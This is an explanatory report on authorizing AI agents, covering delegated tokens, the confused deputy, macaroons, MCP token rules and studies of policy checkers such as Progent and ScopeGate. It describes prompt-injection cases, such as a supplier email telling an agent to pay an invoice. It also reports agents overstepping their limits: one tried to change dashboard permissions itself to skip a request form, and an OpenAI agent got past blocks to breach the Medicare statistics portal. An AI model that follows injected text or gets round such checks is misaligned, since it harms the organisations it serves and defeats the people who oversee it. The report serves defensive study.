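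Another option is to let Maria's authority outlast her session. For cases where the user has gone, Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to make such long-running work more common. The log will then show Maria's name on a payment made while she was asleep. If she changes jobs and the authorization server rechecks her permissions at each renewal, A's payments may stop without warning. If the server doesn't recheck them, the agent continues with authority that Maria no longer has. A's administrators have to decide whose authority the nightly job carries and who is responsible for it.

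### The confused deputy

An agent with authority from more than one source can use the wrong authority. The standard example is a "nearly true story" about the timesharing company Tymshare, from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare's customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, from a directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

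Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler acted on Tymshare's authority when it wrote the statistics and on the user's when it wrote the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which authority a given write should use. Hardy considers having the compiler reject a list of file names, but someone would have to add every new sensitive file to the list, and some users had good reason to write to SYSX. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to select one of its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two.

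Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

An agent that uses a shared account can make almost the same mistake as the compiler. If Maria asks it to summarize invoice 1042, the service lets it read the invoice because the account has permission, whether or not Maria does. The compiler likewise took a file name from the user and wrote to that file with its own permission. A delegated token corrects this because the service then checks whether Maria may read the invoice.

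Prompt injection produces a harder version of this problem. A supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to pay invoice 1044 at once. The supplier can't access the invoicing service, but Maria can, and she is allowed to pay that invoice, so checking her permissions doesn't stop the payment. The agent's payment limit does, and a grant that covered only invoice 1041 would too. But an instruction to pay invoice 1041 before A has received the goods would pass all three checks.

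Capabilities have the same limitation. If Maria gives the agent a separate capability for each invoice she wants paid, it can't pay any others, but an injected instruction can still influence when and in what order it uses the ones it has. According to Biometric Update, under NIST's principles, addressing the confused deputy problem takes a combination of controls: delegation, least privilege, separating policy from the agent's own decisions, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

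### Attenuation

Permissions are harder to keep narrow when agents hand work to one another. Attenuation means that a handover can narrow authority but never widen it. If Maria's agent hands work to a second agent, it can pass on only permissions it already holds. Token exchange allows attenuation but doesn't guarantee it, because the authorization server sets the scope of each new token.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a kind of token, called a macaroon, with attenuation built in. The holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued the token, but can't remove the caveats already there. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

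The invoicing service keeps a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier 8812, which represents access to all of A's invoices. Each later code uses the previous one as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "8812")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "invoice = 1041")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time before 17:00")
```

A macaroon contains its identifier, its list of caveats and only the latest code. Maria's agent holds the version that ends in s2, which allows payment of invoice 1041 at any time. To restrict a second agent to this afternoon, it adds a time caveat, computes s3 and hands over the macaroon with s3 in place of s2. The second agent can add another caveat, using s3 as the key. To remove the time limit, it would need s2, which it can't derive from s3.

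When a request arrives, the service recomputes the whole chain from K and the listed caveats. If someone has deleted or altered a caveat, the final code won't match. The service then checks that every caveat holds for this request. Adding a later caveat of "time before 23:00" gives no extra time, because the earlier limit still applies. A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as confirmation from an approval system that it has cleared the payment.

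Once a caveat is added to a macaroon, it can't be removed, but nothing in the design forces anyone to add one. If Maria's agent passes on its own macaroon unchanged, the second agent gets all of the macaroon's authority. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a stolen one works unless its caveats prevent that. Because checking the chain requires K, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it.

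### Which tokens MCP allows

MCP adds a further handover when an MCP server calls another API. The client must specify which MCP server a token is for when requesting it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids that server to forward the token to the API. The server needs a separate token from the API's authorization server.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding tokens can bypass controls such as rate limits and make the audit trail unreliable. The API's log may show the request as coming from another source instead of the MCP server that sent it.

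An MCP server can comply with the ban without identifying Maria to the invoicing service. It could accept a token issued for Maria, check it properly and then call the invoicing service with a single service account that it uses for everyone. The invoicing service would still have no user to check. Token exchange can solve this problem. In a similar example from Jones and colleagues, a server trades the token it received for one that a backend service will accept.

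These OAuth rules apply to MCP over the web. Under the specification, when the client starts the MCP server as a local process and communicates with it directly, credentials should come from the environment, such as settings on the user's computer. An auditor has to check those settings, which could contain Maria's personal API key.

MCP's documentation also describes a confused deputy attack on proxies, which are MCP servers that connect many clients to one outside service. The outside service recognizes only the proxy. Once Maria has approved the proxy, her browser keeps a cookie that records her consent. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends Maria a link. When she clicks it, the outside service's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker, who can use it to act as Maria. MCP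 therefore requires such a proxy to get her consent for each new client before it forwards the request.

### Caller identity confusion in MCP servers

Deployed code often doesn't follow these rules. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call caller identity confusion, in which an MCP server obtains authorization once and then uses it to run tool calls from any caller. One server they describe uses a powerful token to log in to the messaging service Slack when it starts. Anyone who can reach that server can then read or post messages without a Slack credential.

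The sample consisted of 6,137 publicly available servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. A program traced the code from where a tool call arrived to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and searched that path for an authorization check. When the effect of a check was unclear from the code, the researchers ran the server locally and observed whether calls succeeded.

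They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Three patterns account for these:

- 1,279 servers had tools with no authorization check.
- 242 checked once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.
- 1,639 checked while running but relied on partial checks or on shared information in memory.

These counts add up to 3,160, presumably because one server can show more than one pattern. The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 with neither verdict. Of the 5,400 servers that received a verdict, 52.7% were rated insecure. Among servers with more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, 34.8% were rated secure, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group was small.

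These figures describe code, so they don't show how many running systems an attacker could exploit. A server with no caller check may do little harm on a laptop where only its owner's agent can reach it. In a hand-checked sample of 100 projects, the detection program missed 7.7% of the authorization in Python projects and 9.9% in the others, which could make some sound servers look insecure. It also reported authorization that wasn't there in 4% to 5% of cases, which could hide some insecure servers.

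*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote servers offered tools without any authentication, as Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) report in *Delegation Without Trust*. Some of those tools may be meant for the public. But the measurement study also found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers using OAuth that it tested.

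### Four frameworks and a broker

In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi studied the software that developers use to build agents. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output, and examine whether the surrounding software would still stop the agent from exceeding the authority it was given. The threats they consider are a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent (an agent to which another agent has delegated part of its work).

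They examined MCP and three frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran only LangGraph, using a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. By default, none of the three frameworks protected against any of the threats by confining the agent. MCP offered partial protection, mainly because each token works at only one server, but it neither requires authority to narrow at each handover nor records delegation from one agent to another.

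None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the result means developers have to supply one. Dantuluri and Sundi cite similar findings from Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which found that LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit did not, by default, check authorization again for the specific arguments in a model's tool call.

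Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a component that sits between agents and tools. At each handover it issues a short-lived token that is narrower than the last and works only for the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call against that token. They generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when it held the same broad bearer token as the main agent, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

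The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 follows largely from the setup. A sub-agent can reach whatever its token covers, whether that is everything or only its subtask, so 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks in the scenarios. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on such choices, and put more weight on the fact that a sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment. Their code did enforce the narrowing in the experiment, and it withstood 11 direct attacks and 200,000 forged tokens, but the experiment doesn't show how narrowly a real company would define its subtasks.

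The tests did not use a live model, and the two authors have not connected the broker to the frameworks or released it. They work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles.

They also report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but it can do so only when the attacker wants something outside the delegated task. If a sub-agent's task is to pay invoice 1041, the broker will refuse an injected request to pay invoice 1042. But it will carry out an injected request to pay invoice 1041 before the goods arrive, unless the grant requires delivery first.

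## What an agent may do on a particular call, and where the check should sit

Maria could write a precise grant because paying this week's invoices has predictable steps. If she instead tells her agent to sort out a dispute with A's packaging supplier, the agent will have to read old emails before it knows whether to compare invoices, correct a purchase-order reference or pay an overdue bill.

Tasks like this are the basis for an argument that fixed permissions don't suit agents:

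1. Least privilege requires someone to know, before a task starts, which permissions it needs.
2. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows this.
3. A fixed grant will therefore either be too broad or stop the work.

The argument counts strongly against a single permanent grant that covers everything an agent might ever do, but much less strongly against permissions that someone sets for each task or that software checks on each call.

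### Whether anyone can set permissions in advance

Many business tasks repeat, and someone can list the access they need. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes task-scoped permission, a grant that covers one run of one task and expires when the run ends. The owner of a nightly reconciliation job might write a template once, allowing the agent to read three tables and post to one channel. The intersection rule then applies to each run, with the template as the grant. An agent that needs more access has to start a newly authorized task.

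Templates can be wrong, so Silverlock suggests reviewing them against records of past runs. A permission that many successful runs never used is a candidate for removal, but the permission may exist for a rare recovery procedure. A request that the system keeps refusing may come from an attacker trying to make it look routine. A person therefore decides whether to change the template, and any change applies only to later runs.

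The supplier dispute doesn't fit a template well. For tasks like that, someone can wait until the agent has a plan and derive the permissions from it. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that does this using the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Suppose the invoicing service offers three scopes, and the agent plans to read one invoice and pay it:

```
invoices:read      permits 2 functions
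payments:create    permits 1 function
invoices:admin     permits 9 functions, including those 3

invoices:read + payments:create    cost 2 + 1 = 3
invoices:admin                     cost 9
```

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of functions it permits. It then finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan, and asks the user to approve any she hasn't already granted. Finding this set requires an optimization program because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 functions can each be authorized in more than one way. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models scored 70% to 83% on minimality and open models scored 20% to 34%.

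If the plan changes, MiniScope calculates which extra permissions the agent needs and asks the user again. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete messages. This protects the user only if she notices that replying to an email shouldn't require deleting one.

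The lowest-cost set may also not be the safest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost rule to choose among the remaining options, without discussing whether there is a unique best answer. For example, one scope might permit reading invoices and suppliers' addresses, and another might permit reading invoices and suppliers' bank details. Each permits two functions and neither contains the other. A can't choose between them by counting functions, though A would surely prefer the scope with the addresses.

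So least privilege only requires someone to know the permissions before the call that uses them, which may be after the task starts. Step 1 of the argument is too strong, and step 2 is true of only some tasks.

#### Permissions that name the values

Scopes are too coarse even for predictable tasks because, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) observes, they name an operation but not its values.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let an application ask for something more specific. For one payment, the request might contain:

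```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "identifier": "1041",
  "max_amount": "2000.00"
}]
```

A token issued on these terms should not work for invoice 1043. But the format only specifies how to express the limit. The product manager Vivek Vuppala explains in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that the organization has to decide what a user may delegate, and the receiving system has to enforce it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, add that the authorization server needs information about the agent's assignment. A request that names its objects can't cover objects that don't exist yet. If the agent opens a dispute with the supplier, the service returns a new case number, and someone must decide whether the agent may act on that case.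 *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate decision, made after the permitted call.

#### Broad reading, narrow writing

A grant can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Maria could let the agent read all of A's invoices and correspondence with suppliers, but require specific permission for each payment. The agent could then find out what the work needs before it asks to pay anyone, so the two options in step 3, "too broad" and "stops the work", are not the only ones.

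The arrangement carries a risk, because an agent can come across both secrets and hidden instructions when it reads. An agent may also use permissions it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time.

### Checking the values in a call

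A narrow permission to pay needs a rule about the values in each payment request. Suppose the agent's payment tool takes an invoice number, an amount and a destination account. A's policy is that the agent may pay only A's invoices, up to $10,000 each, to an account that A already knows:

```
allow pay_invoice(invoice, amount, account) when
    owner(invoice) == "A"
    and 0 < amount <= 10000
    and account in KNOWN_ACCOUNTS
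otherwise refuse
```

| Invoice | Amount | Account | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | $2,000 | Known | Allow |
| 1042 | $3,000 | Known | Refuse: the invoice belongs to B |
| 1044 | $50,000 | Known | Refuse: over the limit |
| 1041 | $2,000 | Unknown | Refuse: unknown account |
| 1041 | `NaN` | Known | Refuse: not a valid amount |

The `NaN` in the last row means "not a number", and in most languages any comparison of size with it is false. A rule written as "refuse if the amount exceeds 10,000" would therefore allow a call whose amount is `NaN`. An early version of ScopeGate, a policy checker, had this bug. Its developer, Mellafe Zuvic, found it in testing and rewrote the rule to require a finite number within the permitted range (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, 2026).

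The model supplies the invoice number, the amount and the account, but it must not supply the facts that the policy compares them with. If the agent could add entries to `KNOWN_ACCOUNTS`, an email that led it to try to pay a new account could also lead it to add that account to the list. For the same reason, ownership must come from the invoicing service's records.

The policy would still allow the agent to pay invoice 1041 twice. To prevent this, ScopeGate can require an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when software retries a request, so the service can recognize the repeat. The surrounding software must supply the key, because if the model made up a new one for each attempt, the service would treat each attempt as a new payment.

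Developers who want such checks usually have to add them, because LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit by default limit only which tools an agent has. LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. An attacker's account number would pass that check because it has the right form.

The Stripe toolkit matters most because it handles payments. It offers a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted scope, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose. Stripe's servers may run further checks, but Mellafe Zuvic couldn't confirm this from an audit of public code.

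To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system, and ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could read ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These tests of ScopeGate are small, and the person who built it ran them, but the finding about the frameworks doesn't depend on them.

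### Letting a policy change during the task

The supplier dispute would need a different policy from the weekly payment run, and someone has to write each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy consists of rules like the one above. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these rules and blocks any call they don't allow.

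As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. This is risky because the new information may include an attacker's text. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy that comes from a model, even indirectly, because whatever corrupts the call could also corrupt the policy. Shi and colleagues accept the risk but limit what a corrupted proposal can do.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed replacement. Progent applies the change automatically only if

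A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Progent uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, to look for a call that P′ allows and P does not.

Suppose the current policy allows payments up to $10,000 to accounts S-17 and S-22:

| Proposed policy | Newly allowed call | Result |
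|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000, to S-17 | None | Applied automatically |
| Up to $500, to S-17 or X-99 | $100 to X-99 | Needs approval |

The proposal in the lower row cuts the limit by 95%, so a person skimming it might think it is stricter, but the solver finds the new account.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

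For these headline results, the software automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well the model writes rules, not how much protection comes from refusing expansions. Refusing every expansion gave a lower attack rate, and a human reviewer who also checked the initial policy brought it to zero.

The initial policy, without later changes, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. The AgentDojo tests also let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout. These results count against step 2 of the argument at the start of this section, because the user's request was usually enough to predict which consequential calls the task needed. However, AgentDojo's tasks are probably more clearly stated than a supplier dispute.

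The main tests of Progent used GPT-4o, now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. But companies don't always use the most resistant model. In the injection tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

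### Checks that depend on earlier calls

A's policy refuses a $50,000 payment on invoice 1044. If the service accepts part payments, the agent could pay $10,000 five times, and each payment would pass the check. To enforce the limit, the check has to add each new payment to what the agent has already paid. Surapani and colleagues name such limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

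Combinations of calls can also leak data. Suppose the record for invoice 1041 includes a note on the highest price that A would accept from the packaging supplier. Maria's agent makes two calls:

```
read_invoice(1041)                         allowed: the invoice belongs to A
send_email("sales@packaging.example", …)   allowed: a known supplier
```

If the email mentions the price, A has lost its negotiating position, although both calls complied with policy. Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it, as Zhou and Zhang point out. But the check on the email receives only a permitted recipient and some text. Searching that text for the figure in the note would miss a paraphrase such as "we could go about 10% higher".

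*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. While an agent is answering a sales inquiry, the user permanently allows it to search files and send email. Later the agent searches the whole home directory, compresses a sensitive file it found there and emails it out. A filter that looks for sensitive text would find nothing, because compressing the file changes its contents.

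The ConLeash system instead tracks where data came from. It labels the file as sensitive, carries the label over to the compressed copy, and blocks the email because the user had ruled out sending such files outside the company. This works well for files but is harder for text that a model writes, because nobody can easily tell which of its inputs influenced a given sentence. A cautious system therefore has to treat everything the agent writes after reading the note as sensitive.

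Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" takes this cautious approach. When the agent asks for protected data, the system removes some of the agent's other permissions, such as permission to send anything outside the company, before releasing the data. The order matters because an agent may have several calls in progress at once. The agent doesn't get those permissions back during that task.

Maria's agent could therefore not write to the supplier after reading the note. This would prevent the leak, but the agent could not settle the dispute alone. Silverlock accepts that a coarse policy will also block harmless actions. One remedy is to remove the note from the invoice before the agent sees it, which requires checking what a call returns as well as what it sends.

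### Four places for the check

Software can apply these rules at several points between the model and the data, and each point has different information.

| Place | What it can take into account | How a call can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The task and everything else the model has read | The model misreads or ignores the rule, or follows an attacker's text |
| The software around the model | The task, the arguments and earlier calls in the same run | The agent uses a command or built-in tool outside the checked path |
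| A gateway | Requests and responses from many agents, where it can interpret them | The agent has a credential and a network route that bypass it |
| The receiving system | The caller, the record, its owner and its current state | Another function lacks the check, or the agent obtains a stronger credential |

Rules in **the prompt** can draw on the most context and can cover things that are hard to turn into code, such as "don't reveal our negotiating position". They are also the weakest, because the model that has to follow them is the one an attacker is trying to mislead.

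**The software around the model** has access to the agent's current task and can distinguish reading from updating. Silverlock recommends that this software finalize the complete request, check it, and then send exactly that request, because any value changed after the check would go unchecked. Which tools the check covers depends on how developers install the software. Progent can run as a proxy, which requires no change to the agent's code but misses tools built into the agent. Running it inside the agent covers those tools as well.

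**A gateway** can apply one policy to many agents, including those whose code A can't change, but it may not be able to interpret the data passing through it. To remove the internal note from an invoice, the gateway has to identify which field contains it. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 came with a description of the structure of their output. A gateway that handles only network connections has even less information, and may have access only to the destination of encrypted traffic.

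**The receiving system** is the only one of the four that a direct API request can't bypass. Vuppala's article in Biometric Update describes a test of an agent that could file requests for access to company dashboards. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. Vuppala recommends giving the agent a credential that can only check permissions, so that the application refuses the change regardless of why the agent attempted it.

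But the invoicing service has no record that Maria asked only about a supplier dispute, or that the agent has just read a suspicious email. It also can't stop a leak through the email system. And it has to distinguish the agent from Maria, but whether it can depends on the kind of credential the agent presents.

Mellafe Zuvic writes that ScopeGate gives the same protection whether it runs inside the application, beside it or at a gateway, provided that every consequential call passes through it. That condition is hard to meet. In the PocketOS case, the deletion request would have bypassed any check outside Railway's own service unless that check also controlled the agent's network access. MiniScope and the system by Millstone and colleagues both keep the real credentials where the agent can't read them, which helps only until the agent finds another credential elsewhere.

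Ownership checks and payment limits belong in the invoicing service because it has the records and receives every request. Rules about the task, or about data moving between services, have to be enforced in the surrounding software or a gateway. If A buys its invoicing service from a supplier, it may not be able to add a payment limit there. The next best option is then a gateway that holds the only working credential.

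### What the tests measured

Millstone and colleagues directly compared a prompt with a gateway-like boundary. They work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the boundary. Their simplified version checked each request, narrowed it if necessary, and removed or masked protected data in the response. Four models attempted 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. Some agents received only a basic prompt, some received six data-handling rules, and some received both the rules and the boundary.

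| Outcome | Basic prompt | Prompt with rules | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The written rules made the agents much more discreet in their answers but hardly changed what they read. In most of the failures that the boundary prevented, protected data would have reached the model, which creates a risk of a leak but is not itself a leak. For an organization concerned mainly with forbidden changes, the more relevant result is the fall from 5.5% to zero. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each group of related tasks equally, the boundary reduced the overall failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95%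 confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

When a second model reviewed the agent's answers, the failure rate was 58.6% for the one agent model tested this way, because the reviewer saw each answer only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

Much of the fall in completed tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, may have been intended, because the boundary was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. If agents without the boundary completed those 12 about as often as the others, those tasks account for roughly 13 of the 18 points. The rest came mainly from tasks that the agent could attempt only with filtered data. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, so the experiment can't show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

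Information still leaked in a few cases. Four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received but had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the agent searched on the hidden email field and used the number of matching records to test its guesses.

Other studies measured different things, so their results don't rank the systems:

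| Study | Protection | Effect on legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task completion about the same | Not compared here |
| Li and colleagues | Caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's consent | 98.3% of harmless calls ran without a prompt | 8.2 milliseconds per step |
| Zhu and colleagues | Found smaller sets of permissions than language models did | Asked the user to confirm in 18% to 60% of cases | 1% to 6% |

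Li and colleagues' figures come from 984 prepared sequences of calls. In 50 sessions with real agents, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded the user's consent, or 95.5%. The delays are small because these checks run ordinary code. Having a language model judge every call would take far longer. Refused work and questions to the user are a larger drawback than the delays.

### When to ask a person

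Some payments depend on facts that a policy can't check. For example, a supplier writes that it has changed banks, and the agent asks to pay the new account. The policy will block the payment because the account is unknown, but the supplier may really have moved. Maria can phone the supplier to check. A human decision also gives A someone answerable for the payment, and in the Progent tests, human review stopped the remaining successful attacks.

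These benefits depend on the person paying attention. NIST warns that heavy reliance on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares this to a login attack in which criminals send repeated authentication prompts until the victim approves one. Agents that keep asking for permission likewise train people to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The approval then no longer shows that anyone accepted responsibility for the action, which was a main reason for requesting it.

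NIST's warning is a judgment, not a measurement, but the number of prompts can be high. MiniScope's range of 18% to 60% came from a simulation of three months of Gmail use, and the rate varied by type of user. Progent needed approval for only 6% of policy changes in AgentDojo. The two rates count different events, and neither study shows how carefully an employee would read a request after dozens of others that day.

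People avoid permission prompts by choosing "Always allow", which can be worse than having no prompt because the permission often covers a whole tool. Li and colleagues found that in current software, permanent permission to search files, granted for one sales inquiry, also lets the agent search for passwords later. The MCP specification requires applications to get the user's consent before running a tool, but the protocol can't enforce this and doesn't define how to limit consent to particular values.

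ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as always allowing searches within one folder. In a study, 16 participants granted these limited permanent permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted permission for a whole tool in the ordinary interface, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. These results are encouraging for the prompt's design, but a short study can't show whether people would still read the choices after months of use.

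The better remedy for fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Rules can allow A's routine payments to known accounts and refuse all payments on B's invoices, so Maria reviews only the few cases that need her knowledge. Silverlock likewise reserves approval for exceptional decisions, and Millstone and colleagues advise reviewing the policy when the number of approvals rises.

As with deletions, the approval has to depend on something the agent doesn't hold. For a risky payment, Vuppala suggests a passkey or a biometric check. The record should state what Maria saw, including the amount and the new account. The approval should cover only that payment and expire if unused. The payment service should take the details from the approved record, not from the agent, so that a later change to the account number sends the request back to Maria.

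## How speed, volume and credential use change the threat

Ownership checks, payment limits and narrow tokens would be just as useful if an ordinary script called the API. Scripts have called APIs for decades, much faster than anyone can click, so a skeptic can argue that agents pose no new threat.

### The case that nothing is new

A few lines of code can request invoice 1, then invoice 2 and so on, hundreds of times a second. If the service never checks that the caller owns each invoice, this loop will copy every customer's invoices. In September 2022 the Australian telephone company Optus reported a breach that affected 9.5 million customers, according to Cyprus Mail. In *Agents Turn Broken Auth Into a Breach at Machine Speed*, Lane (2026) blames the breach on an exposed API with insufficient authorization controls and a caller willing to work through the records.

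An agent is often slower than a script because the model has to produce each tool call before the application can send it. The agent can write and run a script, but then it is only as fast as any other script. Lane compares agents with a human attacker who works by hand or scripts "something clumsy", which overstates the agents' advantage over a competent programmer.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported much of the skeptic's case. Since September, it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, which developers originally built for legitimate security testing, use several agents to probe a system for weaknesses. The attackers were not exploiting "new or novel" weaknesses, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.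 They looked for problems such as API flaws, leaked or default passwords, and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

But the NCSC also found that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, increased the scale of their attacks and reduced their costs. This weakens a protection that companies had relied on. Lane argues that they could live with many flaws partly because exploiting them at scale was tedious. For example, a company might not have checked whether users owned the invoices they requested, because it assumed nobody would bother to try every invoice number.

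The NCSC's finding describes what attackers did that autumn, often with cheap open models, and is not a forecast. A week later the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organization.

The skeptic is right about the flaws and the top speed, but the argument is weaker on what the caller does next, especially when a request fails.

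### After a refusal

Suppose A's weekly payments run from a script, and the service rejects the payment for invoice 1044 because it exceeds the limit. The script stops or repeats the request, because its author wrote no other instructions for that case. An agent instead uses a model to choose its next step based on the error message. The agent might ask Maria, but it might also split the payment into five, look for an older payment function, or search the company's files for a token with a higher limit.

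A simple calculation shows why this persistence matters. Suppose each alternative route has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who gives up after three attempts has about a 3% chance of getting through. After a hundred attempts the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real routes are not independent, because one well-placed check can close all of them. This is another reason to put the check in the receiving system. The service can also suspend a caller after, say, five refusals, which would cut the chance to about 5% in this example, but a legitimate agent working from an outdated list of invoices would sometimes reach that limit too.

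#### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

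| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from one agency, then breaches the Medicare portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
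| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it "found a way around those blocks". This is a politician's description rather than a log, but the documents also describe the agent failing at one agency before it moved to another. The documents fit less well with an earlier statement by his deputy, Richard Marles, who said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent's contact with three other sites appeared "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the agency that had turned the agent away.

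The direct harm seems to have been small. The portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent did obtain some non-public material, including internal file names. Because this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, the case does not show how often a commercial product would behave this way.

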